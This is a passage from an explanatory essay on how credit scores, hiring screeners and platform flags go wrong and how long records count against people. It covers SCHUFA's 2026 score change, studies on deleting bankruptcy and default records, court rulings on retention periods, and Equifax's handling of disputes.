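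The best measurement so far comes from Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, who analysed about 4 million applications to 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants play a set of online games, and a model for each position decides from their play whether to recommend them. The vendor stores the results and reuses them for any further application within 330 days, so one bad afternoon can count for most of a year. On average the models recommended against 42% of applications. If each decision were independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would fail at all four. The actual figure was 10%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% failed at all ten. (Some positions are stricter than others, but the rate of total failure was also higher than chance in the researchers' own comparison, which allows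 for this.)

By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms without a common screener, and found that the rate of total failure was what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured callbacks. The pymetrics study also does not show that the repeated rejections were mistakes. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, and someone who would be bad at ten jobs should be rejected for all ten. When the vendor ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But to bring the risk of total failure below 0.1%, applicants would need to apply to 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

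Using different products from the same supplier may be less of a problem than using the same product. In a simulated job market, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that clearly more applicants got no interviews when every firm used the same language model than when firms chose models at random. The increase was fairly small when firms used different models from one company or each chose among the latest models.

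Hedden and Raghavan think that critics exaggerate the danger. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will go without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A shared algorithm might leave out the same ten every year, but they answer that any decent algorithm responds to changes, such as recent performance and new qualifications. That answer is weakest for a persistent profile, because a false flag doesn't change when the person behaves well, and a suspended courier has no recent performance. Hedden and Raghavan also concede that, in their model of repeated choices, several assessors that learn separately are more likely to find the best option in the long run than one shared assessor, because an unlucky start with one doesn't affect the others.

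One argument for a shared algorithm is that its faults are easier to find and remove. The same applies to a shared entry. If all five delivery companies check Petra with one vendor that holds a false entry about her, a single successful dispute clears her with all of them. Suppose that half of disputes succeed. With one shared entry, she has a 50% chance of being cleared everywhere; otherwise, she is cleared nowhere. With five separate false entries and five independent disputes, she has a 3% chance of clearing all of them and a 97% chance of clearing at least one. Petra needs only one company to take her on, so she is better off with separate errors. A traveller wrongly placed on a watch list needs every airport to let them through, so they are better off with one shared entry.

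The advantage of a shared entry also depends on whether corrections reach every company that uses it. If the companies keep their own copies, Petra will still have five wrong records after the vendor corrects its own.

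## Why can a score change when the person has not?

The errors described so far began with a false statement about somebody, such as "suspected false delivery", but a score can also drift when the person's file is accurate and their behaviour has not changed. The cause can be a new formula, a changed economy, retraining on data that the assessor influenced, or a change in what data suppliers send. The best-documented recent case involves SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people.

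### A new formula at SCHUFA

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA replaced a model that used about 250 data attributes with one that uses 12 criteria, according to the lawyer Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA adds up the points for each criterion to get a score between 100 and 999, and consumers can do the sum themselves. A person with no payment defaults gets 264 points for that criterion, while someone who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. The age of a person's oldest credit card earns 0 to 81 points, with the maximum for cards more than 15 years old, according to Expatica's *Credit score in Germany*.

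SCHUFA's old formula dated from 2016. Since then, small loans have become more common and more people use comparison sites, where every credit card enquiry used to count separately. The new score counts all enquiries within 28 days as one. SCHUFA puts the weight of enquiries at about 20%, down from 40% in the old bank score, so other factors now count for more. The switch could raise the score of somebody who had compared ten cards in a week and lower the score of somebody with few enquiries and a new bank account.

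In June vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, published *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report on complaints about the switch. People said that their ratings had dropped from "very good" or "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One had more than €300,000 available, no debts and a score of 695. Another's score had risen under the old system, then fell sharply under the new one a day later. SCHUFA told a third, who had asked for a review, that the score was correct and could not be changed.

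Consumer advice centres wrote up these cases between March and May 2026 because they were particularly striking. vzbv says in a footnote that they don't show how often this happens, either among people who seek advice or in the population. They also can't show that the new scores are wrong. People whose ratings rose had no reason to complain, and some of those whose ratings fell may be riskier than their old scores suggested. Even the €300,000 in savings is weak evidence of an error, because savings aren't among the criteria Huertas lists.

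SCHUFA says that 83% of consumers stay in the same score class, 9% move up and 8% move down, with most of the drops being from "excellent" to "good". If the 8% holds for everyone on file, about 5.4 million people moved down.

On its website, SCHUFA says in general terms that the old and new scores "cannot be compared". The old base score, which consumers saw, blended separate industry scores, and SCHUFA never passed it on to companies. Someone whose rating fell in March may therefore be comparing a number that no lender used with one that lenders do use. This explains the change in numbers well, but it is less convincing about the labels. Anyone whose rating drops from "excellent" to "good" will assume the words have kept their meaning, and SCHUFA itself compares classes across the two versions in the percentages it gives.

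Lenders don't all see the same number either. About a quarter of the companies that had used the industry scores were using the new one when it launched. In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, SCHUFA forecasts that about half of all customers will be using it by the end of 2026. Both versions remain available until the end of 2028, so two banks could get different scores for the same person on the same day. Banks also request a separate mortgage score about 300 times a week, according to the journalist Hesse (2026) in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. SCHUFA replies that it never promised to offer only one score.

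### What 20 points do at a cut-off

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 100, and that a lender refuses anyone who scores below 500. The lender refuses about 159 of every 1,000 applicants. If a new version of the scoring model lowers every score by 20 points, the lender refuses about 212. The extra 53 are people who scored between 500 and 520 under the old version.

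Everyone keeps the same rank, so the new version is no better or worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. The lender can undo the effect by lowering the cut-off to 480.

Most new formulas also reorder people, which is harder to notice because the refusal rate can stay the same. Suppose the new version has the same mean and spread as the old one and a correlation of 0.95 with it. The lender still refuses 159 people in 1,000, but about 31 of them would have passed under the old version, and about 31 others who would have failed now pass.

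### When other people change

Fybish and Susnjak distinguish external shifts in the data, which would happen without the model, from internal shifts, which the model causes. Either kind can change the mix of people (a covariate shift) or the link between a person's data and the outcome (a concept shift). Comparison sites probably caused both changes, because they led more people to have many credit enquiries and made having many a weaker sign of desperation.

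On a fixed scorecard, a score of 550 stays at 550, although it may now stand for a different risk. The score changes when the assessor recalculates the risks. SCHUFA says it assigns people to statistical groups with similar data in the past. Suppose that 95% of people with files like Jonas's repaid their loans in good years, but only 90% do in a recession. After an update, his estimated chance of repaying falls from 95% to 90%, though he has never missed a bill. This is a realistic possibility, since SCHUFA's chief executive said in an article reposted by the trade association BIIA that more people were having payment problems.

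Jonas's new score may be an accurate estimate for his group, but it worsened because other people defaulted, and he cannot learn that from his own file.

### Retraining on the assessor's own influence

If a tutoring platform lists the tutors with the highest predicted bookings first, its predictions help to produce the bookings. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out what happens when a developer keeps retraining on such data. In the simplest case,

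*f*ₜ₊₁ = (*q* + β*f*ₜ) / (1 + δ)

Here *f*ₜ is the current prediction, *q* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, β is how strongly a prediction affects the outcome, and δ is an optional penalty that pulls predictions towards zero.

A tutor whose teaching alone would bring ten more bookings a month than average has *q* = 10. If β = 0.5, δ = 0 and the prediction starts at zero, successive versions predict 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 extra bookings, approaching 20. For a tutor with *q* = −10, the predictions approach −20. Neither tutor's teaching changes, but the predictions become more accurate each time. If β is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit unless the developer adds a penalty. With β = 1.2 and δ = 1, the first tutor's prediction settles at 12.5.

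The developer can also measure the platform's influence. The first tutor's prediction rose by 5 and then by 2.5, and the ratio of these two changes gives β = 0.5. So half of the eventual 20 comes from the platform's own listings. Hardt shows that this calculation fails if demand or the strength of the influence changes between versions, as demand would around exam season. The calculation also requires every kind of tutor to keep appearing in the data, a condition the platform breaks when it suspends people.

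### Changed inputs

Petra's phone was 140 metres from a map pin when she delivered the meal that got her flagged. Suppose the pin had been at the side entrance until the map supplier moved it to the middle of the estate. Her recorded distance would have jumped even though the courier, the door and the fraud formula had not changed.

Credit files change in similar ways. Some people in vzbv's cases complained that companies' credit checks can lower a customer's score even if the customer pays every invoice, and that customers can't control how many checks a company makes. Another person found a wrong age recorded for their address. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if the person supplied an official certificate, which costs money, and didn't say where the date had come from. Without the source, nobody can tell whether one person's entry is wrong or a supplier has sent thousands of bad dates.

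Some score changes are routine. SCHUFA's *Why has my base score changed* explains that scheduled deletions can raise or lower a score, and that a score can improve as a contract gets older. A bureau knows the deletion dates and contract ages in advance, so it could tell people what to expect.

### When the person changes and the record does not

The reverse fault is a score that stays still when it should move. SCHUFA updates the free consumer account once a quarter, so somebody who settles a debt in early January may see the old score until April. (That is the consumer's view, and a lender may well get newer data.)

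Petra's running average has this fault by design. With a weight of 0.9 on the past, a courier who improves waits 6.6 weeks for the score to reflect half of the improvement. Lowering the weight to 0.5 cuts the wait to one week but makes random variation in the score about 2.5 times as large. Notes in a language model's memory may not fade at all. Leena could spend a year solving hard problems at school, and the tutor would still read that she avoids them.

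### How to tell the causes apart

The easiest remedy is to store the formula version and the input data with every score. The lawyer Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes a man who later took SCHUFA to court. A SCHUFA letter from October 2023 listed the scores the company had sent out about him in the previous year. For enquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain why. If it had included the formula version and input data for each score, he could at least have seen whether his data or the formula had changed.

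Stored inputs also let an assessor split a change into its parts. The lender with the points scorecard gave 550 to someone with one missed payment, three recent applications and eight years of history. A year later, that person has one recent application and nine years of history. Meanwhile the lender has changed its formula to subtract 5 points per application instead of 10, and to add 2 per year instead of 5. The new score is 600 − 60 − 5 + 18 = 553, which looks like no change to speak of. But last year's data would score 541 under the new formula. The new version took away 9 points and the borrower's quieter year added 12. (Changing the data first and the formula second gives +25 and −22, so the lender should choose one order and stick to it.)

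Re-scoring tests do this for many people at once. The assessor keeps a fixed set of cases, scores them before and after every update, and counts how many cross the cut-off in each direction. In the reshuffling example above, 100 cases would be enough to reveal an additional average shift of 20 points, but only about three of them would newly fail. Comparing the effect on different groups takes thousands. A fixed set also can't detect everything:

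| Source of drift | Scores of the fixed cases | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| New formula or model | Change at the update | Cut-off crossings in both directions |
| Changed population or economy | Stay the same until the assessor retrains | Repayment rate at each score |
| Retraining on its own influence | Change with each retraining | Outcomes for a random group that the assessor treats alike |
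| Changed inputs | Stay the same | Sudden jumps in one supplier's data |

Keeping test cases reduces people's privacy. Stegmüller reports in *SCHUFA* that the bureau keeps historical payment data to test its new score, and that these data are missing from the copies people receive when they ask for their file.

Such tests matter even more for language-model graders, because there is no list of points that shows what changed. In the anchoring experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a made-up earlier score lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades but hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B's. A school that switched from the Llama model to the Claude model, and showed the new model earlier marks, could fail many more revised essays of the same quality. The two models come from different companies, so this is only indirect evidence about an ordinary update from one version to the next. The test should also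 include several runs of each case with each version, since some models give the same case different grades from one run to another.

If a new version has shifted the scale, the assessor can link the two scales, as exam boards do when one year's paper is harder than the last. The simplest method matches averages, which turns the old cut-off of 500 into 480. Linear linking also matches the spread:

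new = μ_new + (σ_new / σ_old) × (old − μ_old)

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. If the new version has a mean of 580 and a standard deviation of 80, an old 500 corresponds to a new 500, and an old 700 to a new 660. The cut-off can stay where it is, even though the average has fallen. Exam boards have to allow for different students sitting different papers. A credit bureau has an easier job because it can run both formulas on the same files on the same day. If it compared last year's files with this year's, the link would also remove any real change in how well people repay.

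Linking corrects the change in scale but does not restore people's previous ranking, so the 31 people per 1,000 who newly fail would still fail. A lender could reasonably review those cases by hand before refusing them.

Without a link, nobody should compare scores across versions. This will matter more as people get to see their score history. *SCHUFA erweitert kostenlosen Account um Score-Verlauf* (Hesse, 2026) reports that SCHUFA plans to show users how their score has developed over time. Such a graph needs a visible break wherever the formula changes. The same applies to automatic rules that use scores from several weeks. If a tutoring platform suspends tutors after three weeks below 4 out of 5 and updates its model after the second week, it should re-score the first two weeks with the new model before it counts the third.

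## How long should a record count against someone?

Even when a flag is true and the score computed from it is correct, the flag can count against someone for too long. It can also expire too soon, or protect nobody while it is in force.

### The case for memory

Records deter misconduct, because a courier who steals one dinner risks losing all later work. They also let strangers trust one another. A bank can lend to someone it has never met if a credit bureau has a record of how that person repaid earlier loans. Records can also protect people from someone who has already harmed others, which matters most when the harm is serious.

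Match Group owns the dating apps Hinge and Tinder. After an 18-month investigation of the company, journalists from the Dating Apps Reporting Project reported in The Markup (2025) that Hinge first received a complaint about Stephen Matthews, a Denver cardiologist, in September 2020. He stayed on Match Group's apps until police arrested him in 2023. A jury later convicted him of 35 counts of drugging or sexually assaulting 11 women, and a judge sentenced him to 158 years to life.

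In December 2025 six women sued Match Group, Hinge, Tinder and their former parent company, IAC. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that a woman told Hinge in September 2020 that Matthews had assaulted her, and that the app recommended him to her again four months later. When she reported him a second time, Hinge replied that it had already banned him, would ban him again, and had taken steps to ensure that he "permanently stays off Hinge". The complaint also alleges that he kept using his real name, the same photographs and his own phone number, and that Match Group had no effective way to extend a ban from one app to another. Two of the six women say he assaulted them before the September 2020 report, so a ban in response could have protected at most four of them.

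Match Group did not comment for The Markup's *Dating App Rape Survivors File Lawsuit Accusing Hinge, Tinder of “Accommodating Rapists”* (2025) before publication. In a statement that February, the company had said it was committed to making dating safer and cited its identity checks, AI tools against harassment and portal for police. The defendants have since asked the court to dismiss the case. *Hinge and Match Group File Motions to Dismiss Lawsuit* (2026), by Dormer Harpring, one of the women's law firms, says that one motion relies on a clause in the terms of use that requires users to sue in Texas. Legal analysts told The Markup that the women would also find it hard to overcome Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

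If the allegations are right, Hinge's ban was already permanent, but the company couldn't recognise the man it had banned. The women argue that the company could have blocked a banned user's phone number, photographs and device, used face recognition, and applied each ban to all its apps. These measures would also make a mistaken ban much harder to escape. EconoTimes' *Hinge Faces Proposed $1.7 Billion Suit Over Alleged Unexplained Male-User Bans* reports that another Hinge user sued in November 2026 on behalf of himself and others, alleging that the company had banned him and rejected his appeal without explaining either decision. Hinge's website says that users can ask for a review, and a source familiar with its policies told the New York Post that it reviews accounts individually. The allegations in both lawsuits could be true, since a company can miss dangerous users and also ban harmless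 ones.

### The case for forgetting

Old entries usually say less about a person than new ones. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, points out that people often go bankrupt after an illness, a lost job or a divorce, and that the influence of such events declines over time. This suggests a rough rule: use an entry for as long as the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it does to the person. Suppose that a missed payment raises the chance of another default by *r*, and that this extra risk halves every *h* years. If a default costs the lender *L* and a refusal costs the borrower *C*, the entry is worth using for

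*T* = *h* log₂(*rL* / *C*)

years. With *r* = 10 percentage points, *h* = 2, *L* = €1,000 and *C* = €25, the expected extra loss starts at €100 and falls to €25 after four years. If the harm is 100 times as large, *T* rises to about 17 years. If only half of such entries are true, *T* falls by just one half-life, from four years to two.

So a report of rape justifies a far longer record than an unpaid phone bill does, even where some doubt remains. But *C* depends on who uses the record. Losing his profession would harm a wrongly accused man far more than losing a dating account, so a report that justifies closing his account may not justify barring him from his profession.

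The rule leaves out incentives. If every lender will refuse someone for life, paying bills on time won't help them get credit, so a permanent penalty removes a reason to improve. A short penalty can weaken the incentive to repay, because people have less to lose by defaulting when they expect their record to be cleared soon. Critics of privacy law have long objected that deleting data invites fraud.

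### A market that never forgets

In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2024) show that forgetting can also benefit the people who use the records. In their model, each seller is either good or bad and can change from one to the other. Buyers learn the quality after a purchase and always report it truthfully.

Here is an example with invented numbers. At any time 40% of sellers are good, and each seller gets two chances a year to sell. About once every five years a seller goes through a change, such as new management, and then has a 40% chance of being good, whatever they were before. The product costs 1 to make. It is worth 2 to the buyer if it is good and nothing if it is bad, so buyers deal only with sellers who are at least 50% likely to be good.

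If bad records last forever, trade in this market eventually stops. After a bad sale, the chance that the seller has since become good rises over time towards 40%, which is still too low for anyone to buy from them. Without a sale, the seller can't earn a better record. Every good seller eventually turns bad, makes one bad sale and never sells again.

If the record expires after *T* years, the seller rejoins the sellers who have no bad record. Their chance of being good at that moment is

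*z* = μ(1 − e^(−φ*T*))

where μ is the share of good sellers (0.4) and φ is the rate of change (0.2 a year). Buyers can't tell the returning sellers from the rest, so they judge the whole group by its average. The table applies Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas to these numbers and assumes that nobody keeps positive records.

| Years a bad record lasts | Sellers who can sell | Share of these who are good | Net gain per seller per year |
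|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 65% | 0.36 |
| 3.4 | 42% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 27% | 87% | 0.40 |
| 30 | 12% | 88% | 0.18 |
| Forever | 0% | – | 0 |

The best period for keeping a seller's bad record visible is about 3.4 years. A seller who returns then has only a 20% chance of being good, so the next buyer will probably lose money. But later buyers learn from that sale whether the seller has improved. No buyer would knowingly take the risk to help the others, so the bureau has to hide the old record. If it hides records sooner than about three months, too many bad sellers return and buyers stop buying from anyone.

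In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, positive records should lapse even sooner than negative ones. When buyers can pick out the sellers with recent praise, fewer good sellers remain among those without a record, so newcomers can't get started. Elul and Gottardi had concluded nearly the opposite, that credit bureaus should forget defaults and remember repayments forever. They study how records affect people's effort, while Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo mainly study how buyers learn which sellers are good.

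The argument doesn't apply everywhere. If the average seller is good enough for buyers to trust a stranger, trade survives even with permanent records. If sellers change too quickly (in the example, more than twice as often as they get a chance to sell), no record is informative enough to help. The market also fails if good products cost much more to make than bad ones (above about 1.76 here), because buyers won't pay an unknown seller enough to cover the cost of a good product. The model has no false flags. Adding them would probably favour shorter periods, since some excluded sellers would have been good all along.

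### When a bankruptcy disappears from the file

American credit bureaus remove bankruptcy flags from people's records on a fixed schedule, so economists can compare people shortly before and after removal. Musto used data from the bureau Experian on 44,000 people who had filed under Chapter 7, which cancels most debts in exchange for some of the filer's assets. He compared people whose ten-year-old flags had just disappeared with others whose flags remained. For filers with scores between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the population, which is fairly good for past bankrupts, removal lifted their scores past another 19% of the population on average and raised their credit card limits by $1,800. But over the next few years, past filers had lower scores and more late payments than their scores with the flag had predicted.

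*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2016) had a better comparison group for long-run effects. In a Chapter 13 bankruptcy, people repay part of their debts over several years. Credit bureaus delete these bankruptcies after seven years but keep Chapter 7 bankruptcies for ten, so the researchers compared the two groups of filers around the seventh year, using about 400,000 credit files. Removal raised the average score by 10 points, from 596. After three years, it had increased card limits by $1,510, or about half, and card balances by $800. The researchers found less evidence of later trouble than Musto did.

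Even so, bankruptcy flags still had predictive value for lenders after seven years. People whose flag had been removed in the past year were 6.4 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years than people with similar scores who had never gone bankrupt. In the never-bankrupt group, 19.3% fell behind.

The bankruptcy flag had almost no predictive value for employers. Using tax records for 4.7 million people, Dobbie and colleagues found that a recently removed flag changed the chance of being in the same job three years later by less than 0.1 percentage points. Removing the flag also had no measurable effect on work. They could rule out increases of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment and more than 0.8% in earnings. In the formula above, *r* is substantial for a lender and close to zero for an employer, who has no good reason to use a bankruptcy that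 old.

### Default records and jobs in Sweden

Swedish employers seem to care about past defaults. The law there required credit registries to delete a default after three years, but before October 2003 the registries waited until 31 December of the third year. New computers then let them delete each default exactly three years after it was recorded. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 was flagged for three years and eight months, while someone who defaulted in February 2001 was flagged for exactly three years. The change made little or no difference for people who defaulted late in the year.

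In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016) studied pawnshop customers, many of whom had a weak position in the job market. They used the late defaulters to account for other changes in the economy. Removing the flag earlier made people about three percentage points more likely to have a job that year. Having a flag for one year less raised annual wages by about $1,000, while borrowing rose by only a quarter as much.

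Swedish banks can see how many defaults a person has, but employers see only whether there are any. This may explain why a flag affects jobs more than loans. Bos and colleagues found that deleting defaults improved access to credit only for people who had many, but improved employment about equally for people with many and with few. Banks had apparently already been lenient with people who had few defaults, while employers couldn't distinguish them from people with many. A flag without details therefore does the most harm to people whose full record would have reassured an employer.

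The Swedish and American results differ partly because the studies examined different kinds of entries. The Swedish entries were three to four years old and could concern any unpaid debt, while the American ones were bankruptcies at least seven years old. Age can't be the whole explanation, because Dobbie and colleagues also found no significant effect on jobs when 11 American states restricted employers' credit checks, and those restrictions hid newer entries too. Some people may also have moved between jobs even if the average effect was zero. Equitable Growth's *What new administrative data reveals about access to consumer credit* describes later American research in which bankruptcy flags disrupted job finding and business creation.

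### Who paid for Chile's clean slate

These studies show what happens to people whose records disappear, but a large deletion can also affect everyone else, because lenders can no longer tell them apart from the people whose records were deleted. In February 2012 Chile ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting existing defaults for anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000). The order covered 21% of adults. Banks could still see defaults at other banks, but not those at department stores or utilities.

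Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, trained a model to predict each borrower's risk of default with and without the deleted records. After the deletion, people who looked safer without the records borrowed 11.7% more than a comparison group whose predicted risk had not changed, while people who looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Those who looked riskier made up 61% of the population, and total borrowing fell 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. The typical interest rate on small loans rose from 26% to over 31%, and kept rising.

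The people who lost out were mostly those who had no defaults but otherwise resembled people who did. They were poorer than average and took out smaller loans, and they had relied on a clean record to show that they were reliable. Some of the people who gained did so only temporarily, since three years later the number of people with a reported default was nearly back to its old level.

This is a serious objection to deleting records, but Chile deleted last month's defaults along with old ones. A bureau that lets entries lapse after several years withholds much less information. Liberman and colleagues also measured only the credit market, so their results leave out any gains in employment like those in Sweden. Deleting records doesn't always cause losses on this scale, either. In 2017 American bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from credit files. *The Equilibrium Effect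 of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that people whose records were removed became 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card, and that credit moved away from groups in which these records were common, but total credit did not change significantly.

### How long do records last in practice?

Over 90% of countries with credit bureaus had rules for erasing defaults in 2007, but the periods vary widely.

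| Country | Entry | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Negative credit entries | 15 years |
| United States | Chapter 7 bankruptcy | 10 years |
| United States | Chapter 13 bankruptcy | 7 years (the bureaus' own choice; the law allows longer) |
| United States | Other negative entries | 7 years |
| UK and Canada | Negative credit entries | 6 years |
| Sweden | Negative credit entries | 3 years |
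| Germany | Settled debt that a creditor reported | 3 years, or 18 months in some cases |
| Germany | Discharge from remaining debts after insolvency | 6 months |

How long a record counts varies just as much outside credit. According to Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, courts must wait at least one year in Hawaii, five in California and ten in Florida before expunging a minor conviction, and several states never allow expungement. In 2008 eBay began basing its main reputation score only on the past year's feedback. China's social credit rules let people apply to have records removed early, a procedure called credit repair.

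How long a record counts against someone depends on when the period starts as well as on its length. Germany's three years begin when the person pays, so a debt settled 21 months late can count against them for nearly five years after the default. It also depends on who has to follow the limit. As Musto notes, the American limits apply to credit bureaus, and a bank that lost money in somebody's bankruptcy may apparently keep its own record of it forever.

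### Two rulings on SCHUFA

The last two rows of the table come from court cases about SCHUFA. In Germany a court can release an insolvent person from their remaining debts. The public insolvency register shows this discharge for six months, but SCHUFA copied it and kept it for three years. On 7 December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that a private bureau may not keep the information longer than the public register does. The court explained in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that a discharge is meant to let people return to economic life. German lawmakers had decided that six months of publicity was enough. After that, the person's interests outweigh the public's interest in the information, and the bureau must delete the entry.

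The court accepted that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate purpose, but Helbing explains in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023* that this is only the first of three conditions. The storage must also be strictly necessary for that purpose, and the person's interests must not outweigh it.

The second case involved a person who had paid three debts up to 21 months late. SCHUFA kept the entries after payment and told companies that the person's risk of default was "very critical". A court in Cologne awarded the plaintiff €500, reasoning that SCHUFA should delete an entry once the debt is paid, as the public register of debtors does. The German Federal Court of Justice overturned this decision on 18 December 2025. SCHUFA had got its information from the creditors rather than a register, so keeping it did not evade any register's deletion date, as heise's *Credit data storage* reports.

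The data also serve different purposes. According to Freshfields' *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management* (2026), a law firm's briefing for businesses, the register's deadline protects a fresh start, while creditors report late payments so that other companies can judge a risk. The court approved of a code of conduct that generally allows bureaus to keep records of settled debts for three years. The period drops to 18 months if the person had only one such debt, paid it within 100 days of the report, and has no entries in the public registers. Five days later, in *Speicherfristen für erledigte Zahlungsstörungen bei Wirtschaftsauskunfteien* (2025), the appeal court in Nuremberg followed the ruling.

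The two rulings are legally consistent, but together they produce an odd result. The entry for someone discharged from debts they could not repay disappears after six months, while the entry for someone who repaid in full, but late, can remain for three years. A lender is unlikely to see the late payer as the greater risk. The periods differ because lawmakers set a deadline for the first kind of entry and left the second to a balancing of interests.

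The appeal court in Munich found in *Hinweisbeschluss v. 05.08.2025* (2025) that a settled default still significantly raises the risk of another one three years later, so the record is still informative when the three-year limit is reached. SCHUFA argues that without such data there would be fewer loans and higher interest rates. Roughly this happened in Chile, though after a much more drastic deletion. The Federal Court allows a person with an unusually strong interest in deletion to ask for a shorter period than the code's, but the person has to show what makes the case special. The court in Cologne now has to decide whether the plaintiff did so.

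## What does credit reporting show about correcting errors?

People need false entries removed from their files immediately, even though true entries can reasonably stay until their retention period ends. Americans have had a right to dispute entries in their credit files since the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, so there is half a century of evidence on how much such a right achieves by itself. When someone disputes an entry, the credit bureau must carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation" free of charge, normally within 30 days, and delete whatever is wrong or cannot be verified.

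### What happens to a dispute

The most detailed public account is the *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. It covers Equifax's practices since October 2017. Equifax is one of the three national credit bureaus, along with Experian and TransUnion, and processes about 765,000 disputes a month. It accepted the order and a $15 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

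Suppose that in 2024 a card company told Equifax that a borrower named Ines had missed a payment. She had paid, but the company had credited the money to another customer. Ines goes to Equifax's website with a bank statement that shows the payment.

She first has to pick a reason from a menu. The options correspond to less than a quarter of the codes Equifax uses internally, so there may be none for a payment that went to the wrong account. People who phone or write can explain more freely, but Equifax encouraged its staff to use a handful of generic codes. Equifax then sends the card company a form through e-OSCAR, a system it owns with three other bureaus. The form contains one or two numeric codes, sometimes a little text, and a copy of her statement.

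The card company replies with a two-digit code to tell Equifax whether to keep, change or delete the entry, and has no way to explain what it checked. In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax follows the reply without reviewing it and sends the person a standard letter.

Ines's bank statement is her best evidence, and Equifax will probably ignore it. Its staff didn't review most of the documents people uploaded. When they did, they generally required a name, an address and a full account number, so a statement showing only the last four digits would fail. Equifax didn't publish these criteria or tell people why it had rejected a document. In disputes about bankruptcies, it relied on a records vendor, and until February 2023 it generally didn't send the vendor people's documents.

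The result can be hard to understand too. Some letters said Equifax had both verified an entry as accurate and deleted it. About 250,000 people got letters saying a reinvestigation was still under way when it had finished.

### Why the lender's answer usually decides

Asking the card company makes sense because it knows the account better than Equifax does. The value of its answer depends on how it checks, but Equifax receives the same two-digit code for a confirmed entry however the company checked it. Suppose that half of all disputed entries like Ines's are wrong. If a clerk only looks at the account record that the entry came from, the clerk will confirm every entry, and a confirmed entry will have a 50% chance of being wrong. If the clerk traces the payments and catches nine errors in ten, that chance falls to 9%.

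The bureaus have few people to look any further. ProPublica (2026), a non-profit newsroom, reported that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items in 2021. That is some 222,000 items per worker, or about 32 seconds each in a 2,000-hour year. (TransUnion says it has added staff since but won't say how many.)

If Ines disputes the error again, she may do worse. Equifax presumed that a third or later dispute about the same item within 90 days was frivolous unless it contained new information. According to the CFPB, the company had no adequate way to check whether someone was repeating a dispute because Equifax had got it wrong the first time.

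Even a successful correction may not last. Equifax usually keeps a hidden copy of a deleted entry so it can block the entry if it comes back. But the block required a near-exact match, so a false debt could reappear as a new entry when a debt collector bought it and reported it under another name. Equifax had no dispute code for this, so staff treated the complaint as if the earlier deletion had never happened. The CFPB made similar allegations about Experian in a January 2025 lawsuit. Experian denies them and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

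### How often are the files wrong?

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) completed a study of credit reports under orders from Congress. Its 1,001 participants matched the public in demographics and credit scores. According to the FTC, a researcher helped them check 2,968 reports for errors. Participants disputed the errors they found in the ordinary way, and the researchers compared their reports and scores before and after. One person in five had an error corrected on at least one report, 13% saw their score change, and 5% had errors serious enough to put them in a worse risk tier, which can make loans more expensive or harder to get.

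A 2011 study funded by the three bureaus seems to contradict this. The Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), a research organisation, examined the credit reports of 2,338 people. According to American Banker's *Credit Report Errors Are Rare, Industry-Funded Study Says*, only 0.93% of consumers had a dispute that raised their score by 25 points or more.

*Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013) sets PERC's results beside the FTC's. PERC's participants had disputed fewer of the errors they found, so the last column shows what the results would be if they had disputed the rest and those disputes had turned out like the others.

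| Share of credit reports for which | FTC | PERC | PERC, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person saw a possible error | 23.9% | 19.1% | – |
| The score rose after a dispute | 6.6% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| The score rose by 25 points or more | 2% | Just under 1% | 1.9% |
| The person moved up a risk tier | 2.2% | Just under 0.6% | 1.2% |

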